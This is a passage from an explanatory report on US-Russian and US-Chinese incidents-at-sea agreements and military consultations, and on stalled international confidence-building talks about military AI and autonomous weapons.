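The latest publicly announced Russian-American review under the 1972 agreement took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The pandemic had prevented a meeting the year before. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months after the Moscow review, and neither navy celebrated the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022. Winkler thought the invasion could justify ending such agreements but argued for keeping them, since their negotiators had designed them for times of tension. When a Russian fighter and an American drone collided over the Black Sea in 2023, the two governments argued in public and through diplomats. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break an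 agreement can do so.

Chinese and American military leaders spoke in December 2023 for the first time in more than a year. The maritime consultations resumed in April 2024, and another round took place in Hawaii in November 2025. These contacts depend heavily on politics and can lapse when relations deteriorate, so they are least likely to be available after the incidents where they would be most useful. In Shugart's account, China appears to treat military links as a reward for better American behaviour, and it often rebuffed attempts to restore them as close encounters increased.

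Some Chinese officers have shown interest in a more specific agreement. In a February 2020 article, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo argued for US-China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not provide for exchanging data or cover a conventional clash at sea.

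Wider talks on military AI have multiplied but settled little. SIPRI's survey of 2024 describes new forums and initiatives, but *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) describes a deadlock in global talks. It attributes the deadlock partly to a belief that states must trade security against law and ethics. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are continuing, but their drafts would have each state investigate only its own incidents, so two governments that wanted to compare logs would still need a separate agreement.
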